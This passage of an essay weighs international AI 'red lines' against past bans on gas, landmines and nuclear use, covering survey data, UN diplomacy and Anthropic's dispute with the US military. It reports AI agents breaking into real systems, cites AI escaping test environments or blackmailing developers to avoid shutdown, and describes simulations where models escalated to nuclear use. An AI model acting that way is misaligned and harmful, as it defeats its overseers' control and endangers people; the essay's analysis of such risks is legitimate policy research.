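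Armies bought the weapons while diplomats were still discussing them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 military systems with AI that seven countries have deployed. Eight are American or Russian. Some only advise commanders, but others, such as Russia's Lancet drone, reportedly find targets themselves. Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard disagreement over definitions as one of the main barriers to regulation. Critics say the American definition is so broad that it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another influential definition requires a machine to develop abilities beyond what people expected, which would exclude nearly everything now in use.

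By late 2026 the campaign had far more support. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Seven countries had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, and a Peruvian ambassador proposed a compromise that would give negotiators until 2028.

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva in November and did not agree to either plan. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. The parties told a group of experts to draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward".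 *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that campaigners saw the outcome as the lowest common denominator.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts support at more than half of all states, which would be past the tipping point. JURIST describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that support or are open to negotiating such an instrument. Either way, interest is well above one third of states, but there has been no cascade among the states that matter most. The United States and Russia are critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because a ban on autonomous weapons would mean little to a soldier facing an army that had rejected it.

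The new mandate also shows how long a prohibition can take when powerful states want what it would forbid. If the experts finish on time, governments will have spent 14 years on the subject before deciding whether the rules should be binding. By comparison, the Global Call gave governments 15 months to agree on AI red lines.

### Does it take a catastrophe?

The table compares the six cases. The judgements about cost are rough.

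| Case | What came first | What the rules forbid | Who broke them or stayed out | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | A narrow ban (1899), then mass use (1915) | Use from 1925, possession from 1997 | Germany evaded the first ban; Iraq and Syria later used gas | High in 1915, lower since |
| Landmines | Decades of civilian casualties | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | United States, Russia, China and India stayed out; five European states chose to leave | Low in peacetime, higher near a hostile army |
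| Blinding lasers | The ban | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently | No major military power defends them | Very low |
| Reproductive cloning | National bans | Cloning a child; no worldwide treaty | No proven breach | Very low |
| Heritable gene editing | National and European rules | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | He Jiankui, in 2018 | Low so far, higher if editing becomes safe |
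| Autonomous weapons | Deployment, during the talks | Nothing specific yet | United States and Russia oppose an immediate treaty mandate | High |

These cases give some support to the view that only a catastrophe will produce a taboo. Where an advance ban would have required states to give up a lot, they either broke it at the first test, as with gas, or have not yet adopted one, as with autonomous weapons. Finnemore and Sikkink also observe that wars and depressions discredit old ideas and lead people to look for new ones. Henry Dunant, the founder of the Red Cross, began his campaign to protect the wounded after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859.

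But women won the vote in most countries without any disaster to prompt it, and disasters do not reliably produce taboos. The American public approved of the bombing of Hiroshima at first. Autonomous and partly autonomous weapons have killed people in Ukraine without turning the major powers against them. When a disaster leads to a prohibition, the process can take a long time. Ten years passed between the gas attack at Ypres and the Geneva Protocol, and AI has changed a great deal in the less than three years since the Beijing statement.

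Harari, supporting the Global Call, gives the usual reply that people may not get a chance to learn from their mistakes with AI. The pessimists predict that governments will wait for a disaster, and Harari is warning about what could happen if they do. Both could be right, in which case no prohibition would arrive in time.

Much depends on whether a disaster could be bad enough to shock governments but mild enough to leave them in control. Such a disaster is easy to imagine with misuse. An AI-driven cyberattack could close hospitals in several countries and still leave their governments able to pass laws. It is harder to count on with loss of control, because governments might not recover from the first large failure. Smaller failures might serve as warnings, but the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 led to investigations and a pause in some training, and no government responded with a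 prohibition.

The history of gas suggests a reason to draft red lines now, even if they cannot take hold before a disaster. A failed rule can still shape how people interpret the next disaster. If an AI system copied itself out of its developer's control and caused great damage, governments that had already discussed a red line on replication would have a text to start from. Governments without one might adopt whatever ban was available, or build more powerful systems to defend themselves, as Britain turned to gas in 1915.

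Across the six cases, a weapon's military value seems to matter more than whether the harm came before the prohibition. Governments kept prohibitions on weapons of little value even when nothing terrible had happened, and some have abandoned a prohibition on a more valuable weapon despite thousands of maimed civilians. Six cases are very few, however, and these are famous ones, while campaigns that failed early have left less of a record. The reasoning may also be circular, since one sign that a weapon had little value is that armies agreed to give it up.

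If early agreement depends on how much people must give up, governments could agree before a disaster on the AI red lines that few people have a reason to cross. These might include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on systems that deceive their testers, and perhaps on systems that copy themselves without permission. A limit on self-improvement would be much harder to agree on, because developers expect self-improvement to bring them enormous gains. Yet two of the three organisations behind the Global Call made this limit their main demand in September 2026.

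## Does a prohibition hold when breaking it pays?

Armies gave up blinding lasers easily because they had little use for them. A prohibition is harder to keep when breaking it would bring a clear advantage. Researchers have tested this for nuclear weapons with surveys that describe a hypothetical war in which a nuclear strike would help and ask ordinary people whether they would want one.

### How many soldiers is the taboo worth?

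In *Atomic Aversion*, the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria, and that the United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. Those who opposed a nuclear strike seemed mainly worried about its consequences, fearing that other countries would follow the example and use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

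In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino surveyed a representative sample of Americans about a choice closer to the one President Truman faced in 1945 (*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, 2017). In their scenario, Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 60 per cent of respondents would have approved of a strike that killed 2 million civilians, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Approval was about the same when the strike would kill 100,000.

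Almost half of respondents preferred the larger strike themselves, fewer than approved of a president's decision to order it. When the researchers added the option of a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader with a purely spiritual role, 41.1 per cent chose the deal and 40.3 per cent chose the smaller nuclear strike, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a later version of the experiment, in which surveys of 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024 varied the number of soldiers a strike would save from 100 to 40,000. Some respondents saw no figure and read only that the war was causing political trouble at home. Of these, 13.8 per cent chose a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, compared with 50 per cent of those told that 40,000 soldiers were at risk.

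The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference between the groups shows roughly how many people would accept the strike only if the losses were high enough. If nobody becomes less willing as the losses rise, about 14 in 100 would accept the strike with no stated losses, another 36 would accept it at some level below 40,000, and 50 would still refuse. So at most half of these Americans followed a categorical rule, and the true share may be smaller because some of those who refused might have agreed at 400,000.

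Across all the surveys, about 70 per cent of choices were for continuing the ground war, and many people said that killing civilians was wrong however many soldiers would die. But these respondents came from a paid online panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, so the gap between 2015 and 2024 does not show that people changed their minds.

Support for a nuclear strike also depended on the options respondents were given. Some first chose between the ground war and a strike that would kill 2 million people, and 27.6 per cent wanted the strike. When the researchers then added a strike that would kill 100,000, total support for a nuclear attack rose to 40 per cent, although nothing about the war had changed. One person described the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain". Schelling expected people to see a single line between nuclear and conventional weapons, but these respondents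 were comparing death tolls.

*Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews surveys in which the French, British and Israeli publics also supported nuclear use when it worked better than conventional weapons, though support fell as civilian deaths rose. An article in Lawfare describes experiments in the United States and India that varied which country launched the attack. Between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear use even when a foreign country was the attacker, and they judged allies and partners no more harshly than their own government. The targets in these scenarios had no nuclear weapons.

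Other studies have found signs of public restraint. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the 2013 experiment with questions about law and ethics, they found that norms against attacking civilians did restrain people. A study by Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells, summarised by the War Prevention Initiative, found less support for nuclear use among people who had read vivid information about what a nuclear attack does. In Russia, a survey experiment described by the Peace Research Center Prague found that opinion on nuclear use had remained stable since the invasion of Ukraine, despite the government's nuclear threats. So the aversion exists, and information can strengthen it, but for much of the public it is one consideration among several.

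### Does public opinion matter?

One defence of the taboo is that it restrains the people who make the decision, whatever the public thinks. Tannenwald's evidence came largely from what American officials said to each other. *MAD and Taboo*, a survey of 320 current and former US national security officials and 1,303 scholars, found both groups confident that the taboo discourages countries from striking first, though more so for some countries than for others. These answers show how the officials expect governments to behave, but not what they would do themselves with 40,000 soldiers at risk.

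The defence also separates officials from the public more neatly than Tannenwald does. She describes "a widespread revulsion" towards nuclear weapons, and in her account of the Korean War, Eisenhower held back partly because he worried about public reaction at home and abroad. A president who had read the surveys might worry less about that reaction. Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering a nuclear strike in wartime.

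The nuclear taboo therefore gives little reason to count on public feeling to uphold a prohibition on AI. The 64 per cent of Americans who opposed building superintelligence for now, in the Future of Life Institute's poll, were answering a question of principle, as were Americans polled about Hiroshima. By 2015 only 46 per cent of Americans thought the bombing had been right, yet a majority approved of a worse hypothetical attack when they had to weigh it against American lives. Nobody knows how many of the 64 per cent would change their minds if they thought China was about to build superintelligence first.

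Whether a prohibition holds also depends on why people object. Goddard and Larkin separate a taboo on nuclear weapons as such from the rule against killing civilians, and ask what will happen as armies acquire smaller, more accurate warheads. People who object only to civilian deaths could accept a precise warhead aimed at a remote bunker, but accuracy makes no difference to those who object to the weapon itself. Similarly, objections to an AI model that rest only on its poor safeguards weaken as those safeguards improve.

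### The temptation comes with every model

Governments have seldom had much to gain from using a nuclear weapon. Even in the Iran scenarios, the United States was going to win without one. Real temptations were rare, and even then the gain was uncertain. In Korea, for example, many in Eisenhower's administration believed that atomic weapons could stop the Chinese counteroffensive.

An AI developer gains from moving closer to a red line, whereas a state gains nothing from partly using a nuclear weapon. A model that is better at finding software flaws is worth more to customers, defenders and armies. A model that can do more of its developer's research is also worth more. These gains come before anyone reaches the line, and they help pay for the next step towards it.

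How often the temptation comes also makes a difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decision-maker has a 2 per cent chance of giving in each time. If nuclear states faced ten serious temptations in eighty years, the chance that somebody gave in would be

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18,

or 18 per cent. Five AI developers that each finish three models a year would face 150 such decisions in a decade, and the chance would be

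1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95.

These decisions affect one another. Paul argues that each refusal to use nuclear weapons made the next one easier, and the same might happen with AI. But violations could also spread, since a company that sees a rival cross a line and prosper has less reason to hold back. Anthropic cited this kind of competition as its reason for dropping its unilateral commitment to pause.

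The parties to an AI prohibition are companies, and one that holds back can lose customers to one that does not. A government that refrains from a nuclear attack does not give a competitor the chance to carry it out instead. But companies also have to persuade people to work for them. Only a few thousand researchers and engineers can build frontier models, and those who are ashamed of what their employer does can easily find another. Disgrace could therefore hurt an AI company quickly, provided that its staff agree on what is disgraceful.

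### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, a dispute with the US Department of Defense put pressure on two of Anthropic's red lines. The department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, had given Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic refused to let the department use its model Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

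The department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Officials said they had no plans for either of the two uses, but that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do within the law. A reasonable argument for this is that voters and courts can hold a government to account, while Anthropic is unelected. Anthropic answered that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, such as assembling a detailed picture of a person's life from data that is legal to buy.

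Officials threatened to declare Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain and to invoke a law that could compel it to supply the government. These threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that the company was a danger and the other that it was indispensable. On 26 February Anthropic refused to give way. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

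Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. They argued that the department was playing the companies off against each other, relying on each one's fear that another would give in. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the department's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out the same two uses, but the company accepted the lawful-use standard that Anthropic had rejected.

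Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the ban and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. The presidential memorandum of 5 June then made it general policy to act against any supplier that repeatedly restricts government use.

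The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $14 billion a year. The designation was a much bigger threat, because it could drive away customers that also work for the military. Anthropic refused anyway, which shows that a company can keep to a limit at some financial cost. Its refusal also won it admirers, and its app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. Giving in might have lost it the respect of its own staff.

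The two lines also differed in kind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. He said today's AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, and he offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. The weapons line is therefore of the "until it can be done safely" type, and a better model could remove it.

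A limit held by one firm does little to prevent the act, because the department needs only one willing supplier. Suppose that four companies could do the work and that each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is only 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent. The employees who signed the letter asked the companies to stand together for this reason.

In this dispute, the government also punished a company for keeping a rule, whereas the nuclear taboo brings disgrace on whoever breaks it. Under the June memorandum, every other supplier can expect the same treatment. Governments would have to enforce an international red line on surveillance or autonomous weapons, and here the government was the customer that wanted the restriction removed. That is a reason to doubt that companies can establish such prohibitions by themselves. The dispute is less informative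 about red lines on loss of control, since no army wants a system that it cannot switch off.

### When the decision falls to an AI system

So far, the ones tempted to break a prohibition have been people, companies or governments. But an AI system might also cross a line itself, and the nuclear taboo offers a way to examine this because models were trained on a lot of text about it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

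At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each of three levels.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
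| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both by accident) |

The simulation included accidents by design, occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, as a misunderstanding or technical failure might in a real crisis. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of the games, so the models did not choose all of the escalation. But throughout the tournament, no model picked any of the eight options that involved some concession.

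The models did distinguish conventional from nuclear weapons, but mostly discussed moving from one to the other as a matter of tactics. They were much more reluctant to start an all-out war. Payne concludes that they have a firebreak, but at a much higher level of escalation than the one people have kept to since 1945. In Schelling's terms, they settled on "some nuclears", the kind of limit he thought would not hold.

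In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of the games. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called it cautious. Its restraint was real, but it didn't last when holding back meant certain defeat, and a categorical rule has to hold even then.

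Models look much less warlike in other tests. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, each with five options. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of answers were a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and no model chose use more than 1.9 per cent of the time. The answers were also unstable, since all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts when the researchers asked the same question five times.

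Part of the gap between the two studies comes from counting. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn, which makes some 31 decisions per game. At 1.9 per cent per decision, the chance of at least one nuclear use would be

1 − 0.981^31 ≈ 0.45,

or 45 per cent. That is far more than 1.9 per cent, but it is still less than half of what Payne found. The rest presumably comes from the game itself. His models had an opponent who was also escalating, a territory to win or lose, and in some scenarios an instruction that the opportunity might not come again.

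A simulation like this can show that reading about a taboo is not enough to make a model observe it, and that a model's restraint can disappear when conditions change. But the model may have treated the exercise as a game to be won, so the results don't show what it would do with real weapons. Payne also had no human players for comparison. Goddard and Larkin mention a study of Cold War wargames in which the human participants worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers, but they were playing different games. All three of Payne's models have since been superseded. Payne also raises the possibility that human restraint would fail under enough pressure too, and that the world has been lucky to avoid that test.

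Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that people will keep control of the decision to launch nuclear missiles, as Jensen and colleagues note. A government could keep to that red line and still let a language model draw up the list of options, which could influence the decision. In the Iran surveys, adding a single option to the list raised support for a nuclear attack from 27.6 to 40 per cent.

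## Will the governments that matter agree?

A limit on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel on AI puts about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. The American and Chinese leaders have agreed on one limit on AI, which concerns nuclear weapons.

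### One act and an old taboo

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not sign a treaty or arrange inspections.

This limit was easy to accept. It covers one act, and a person either makes the decision or does not. The nuclear taboo had already set nuclear weapons apart, so the two presidents did not have to convince anyone that the act would be terrible. They also gave up very little, since few leaders want to hand their greatest power to a machine. In the earlier notation, the benefit *b* was close to zero, so the agreement is weak evidence that either country would accept a limit that required it to give up something it valued.

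A government does have a reason to automate its retaliation, however, if it fears that a surprise attack might kill its leaders. By most accounts, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system in the 1980s but chose one that left the last step to officers in a bunker. That choice is a little more encouraging, because they kept people in charge despite having a reason not to.

Campaigners have since tried to widen the limit. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts met at the Vatican and issued the Rome Declaration (Clarke 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). They want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. This would cover much more than the final decision, perhaps including the software that advises the officers. But "reckless" is a matter of degree, and no government will describe its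 own integration that way. The 2024 understanding is clearer, partly because it covers much less.

Most of the other proposed red lines have no existing taboo to draw on. Red lines on biological and chemical weapons can build on existing treaties, but few people feel the same way about self-copying software as they do about a nuclear attack.

### Red lines reach the agenda in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states, and 163 countries sent delegations. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. His request for red lines came less than a year after the launch of the Global Call.

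The governments were more interested in capacity, meaning the computers, skills and institutions that a country needs to use and oversee AI. Before the meeting, the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is understandable, because a country without an AI industry can use a new computing centre whatever other countries do, but a red line gives it some protection only if the countries with AI industries comply.

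The co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary of the discussions. Like Guterres's speech, it could not forbid anything. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes as the divide between rich and poor countries, capacity, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. Red lines are not among them, but the list is short and the full summary covers more.

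The UN's scientific panel presented its first report at the same meeting. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the Beijing statement and the Global Call, and Maria Ressa, who announced the Call. The panel seemed the UN body most likely to recommend red lines, but its co-chairs chose to make no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. They did warn that it may be too late to act on the evidence by the time it is clear.

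### Twenty-two leaders and a possible institution

On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains to agree on what AI should never be permitted to do, as reported in Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). This is a much smaller group than the UN's full membership, and a better one to ask, because these governments could stop a developer or cut off its chips.

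Türk also suggested where a red line might go. He told the Human Rights Council that an AI system that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". Under this standard, a single observed act would be enough to show that a system is too powerful, which would spare inspectors some of the arguments about test scores. The OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier would have crossed this line. But Türk can only urge governments to act, and he complained that they had not.

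Two weeks later some of them did act, though not on his suggestion. On 21 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21 by the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan did not sign.

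The strongest sentence in the text is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The leaders do not say what a developer must refrain from doing to keep it there. They make three requests:

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise in evaluation.
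- UN members should "explore creating" an international institution to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

None of these forbids anything. A developer that crossed a threshold would already have broken the rule under a red line, whereas this proposal would have governments meet to discuss it. That could still be useful, because nobody had the authority to declare a breach when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026, and a body that could call governments together would at least have to decide whether something serious had happened. The response would depend on which governments took part, and so far the two countries where a developer is most likely to cross the threshold have not joined.

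The call came at the start of the General Assembly's annual week of speeches. In those speeches, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That is about 70 per cent of the UN's members. Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to start spreading quickly once a third of states have adopted it, but a leader can be worried about AI without supporting any particular rule.

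President Trump used his own speech to reject any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The next day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Earlier in the summer, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. American companies were asking for more international coordination than their government wanted, but they were not asking for prohibitions.

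Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' statements but thought they fell short. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on recursive self-improvement and bar companies that failed to meet basic safety requirements from its market. A country can do these things within its own borders without waiting for a treaty, but a halt to self-improvement work in Finland, for example, would not slow companies in California.

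### A declaration in Paris

France was not among the first to sign the Finnish and Norwegian call, but it produced its own text on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were not listed. Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

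The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a shared public collection of test results, faster reporting of incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Developers also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. These commitments provide for standards and oversight but do not prohibit any capability or use.

One promise the developers made in Paris comes close to a red line that the organisers of the Global Call give as an example, a ban on systems that nobody can switch off. The developers promised reliable ways to switch off any model "within their control". The promise also covers models that are still in training or that only the company's own staff use, which many rules on AI leave out. But a model that has copied itself to somebody else's computers is no longer within its developer's control, so the promise covers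 only the models that are easiest to switch off.

The governments did not publish identical texts. The French text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch one include verification among the results that the signatories call urgent. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word from the same sentence. This may be only a drafting slip, and both versions go on to call for independent evaluation. Still, Bengio had told the Security Council a year earlier that governments needed better verification because they might not trust each other.

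Bengio's organisation, LawZero, endorsed the Paris text, and so did AI Safety Connect, which had published the campaigners' September statement on self-improvement. Supporters of red lines evidently preferred a declaration without red lines to no declaration at all. They may be right that a later prohibition would need evaluation and incident reports. The danger is that governments come to regard the declaration as the agreement campaigners were asking for.

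### A new target, and what happened to the old one

Guterres and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) quotes him asking governments to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI, "backed by independent and credible oversight". In remarks to reporters the same day, he called on them only to "begin discussions" on the framework, not to finish it within a year, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

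The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that need it. It does not include red lines, which Guterres had named as a priority in July. At the summit he repeated that governments should ban autonomous weapons, but for frontier models he asked for risk management.

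The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, has even less to do with red lines. Its main request is for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of chips to give every country access to some computing power, and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

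Mottley was more specific than the document. When asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes and added that it should be a condition of sale. This would give a customer the right to stop using a product. It suits a country that buys AI but does not build it, and Barbados would need only the seller's agreement.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) asked for an international agreement on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. As of early December, governments have not reached one, and nothing they agreed to during the year suggests that they will. In late November the secretary-general was still inviting them to begin discussions, so a finished agreement in December is hardly possible.

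The organisers' FAQ set an easier test, which was that negotiations should be about to start by the end of 2026, perhaps after a joint statement by willing states. The Finnish and Norwegian call is a joint statement, but its signatories do not mention a treaty or a list of prohibitions. Governments are about to miss the deadline even by this easier test.

Guterres's new target runs to late 2027, but governments could meet it in full without forbidding anything, so it does not extend the old one. He leaves office at the end of December and will not be there to press for it, and the UN had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke. One candidate to succeed him has said that AI needs regulation like that of nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and the General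 Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

This slide from red lines to something milder has a precedent. In May 2024, 27 governments and the European Union agreed in Seoul to identify levels of risk that would be unacceptable "without safeguards". Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* used the campaigners' term, but the agreement was about risk thresholds. Governments have been willing to promise thresholds since the year of the Beijing statement, but they have been much slower to say where any threshold lies.

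### What China proposes instead

China supports international governance of AI more openly than the United States does, but that doesn't mean it supports prohibitions. Its main proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the organization's founding agreement in July 2026, and that its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

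Chinese officials present the organisation as a way for countries to innovate together. At the same conference, China's economic planning agency released an action plan covering areas including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. A Chinese research academy also invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. All of this offers countries something they want, as the ranking of capacity-building in Geneva showed. Chinese officials say the organisation would help its members get AI, and their description of it includes no prohibitions.

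This is a sensible strategy for a country that is behind, since China would gain more from spreading its own models and standards than from a ban that preserved the American lead. It might accept a prohibition that did not preserve that lead, and Chinese officials responded warmly when the scientists presented their red lines in Beijing in 2024. But although China says the UN should play the central role, it did not join the Finnish and Norwegian call for UN members to explore creating an international institution, and it was not among the nine governments in Paris.

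If China's organisation grows while the UN's talks continue, governments could have two places to discuss AI, and a country that disliked a limit proposed in one could turn to the other. But an organisation that China leads might be better able to get Chinese companies to accept a limit than UN talks that China only attends. Much depends on whether the organisation's members ever ask for a limit.

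### Rules for the people who use AI

Many governments have begun to write their own AI rules without waiting for the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of 19 countries and territories and the European Union, up to the end of July 2026. It calls these jurisdictions, which include France, Britain, Japan, Kenya, Peru and Taiwan, middle powers because none hosts a frontier AI developer but all have some influence on how people use or regulate AI. The paper sorts each document's provisions into four areas: risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions, and the reporting of serious incidents.

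Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the areas. But only 22 per cent of all the provisions are in binding law, so most are advice or statements of intention. That figure covers every kind of provision, so the share for prohibitions alone could be higher or lower. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Most bodies that evaluate models have no power to act on what they find.

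The study divides prohibitions by target. A *capability* prohibition concerns what a system can do, a *use* prohibition concerns what somebody does with it, and an *outcome* prohibition concerns a harmful result. The researchers found nearly four use prohibitions for every capability prohibition. The debate about red lines has instead focused on capabilities. Most of the Beijing lines concern what a system can do, and the campaigners' latest demand is a limit on self-improvement.

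The main reason for this difference is where the companies are. A Kenyan regulator can punish a Kenyan firm that uses AI to defraud people, but it cannot inspect a training run in Texas. Schwab and colleagues write that these governments deal with companies that they "cannot license or tax". Legislatures are also used to regulating what people and companies do. Officials can enforce a ban on a use through ordinary police and regulatory work, by finding evidence that somebody did the forbidden thing. Enforcing a ban on a capability requires testing the system before anyone has used it, and few of these governments have a laboratory with both the skill and the authority to do that.

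Four in five of the bodies responsible for these rules had their mandates before general-purpose AI existed. A financial regulator that takes on AI will naturally write rules for banks. Enforcement then has to wait for harm, which may be tolerable for social scoring, because a court can order a government to stop, but not for loss of control.

Schwab and colleagues left out military and national security rules because governments often keep them secret. Their working paper therefore covers only civilian AI and does not show whether these twenty governments have set binding limits on their own armed forces' use of AI.

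### Could the others build a norm without them?

A coalition without the United States and China would have some advantages. Tannenwald found that protesters and governments without the bomb did much to create the nuclear taboo, against American resistance. The countries that signed in September and November include large markets and some that make equipment for producing advanced chips. The Paris declaration shows that such a coalition can get promises from leading American companies without their government's signature.

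Access to markets is the most obvious means of pressure. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles before selling in a country. The Beijing scientists had a similar plan to make countries keep to the red lines. Whether it would work depends on a detail of the rule, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate.

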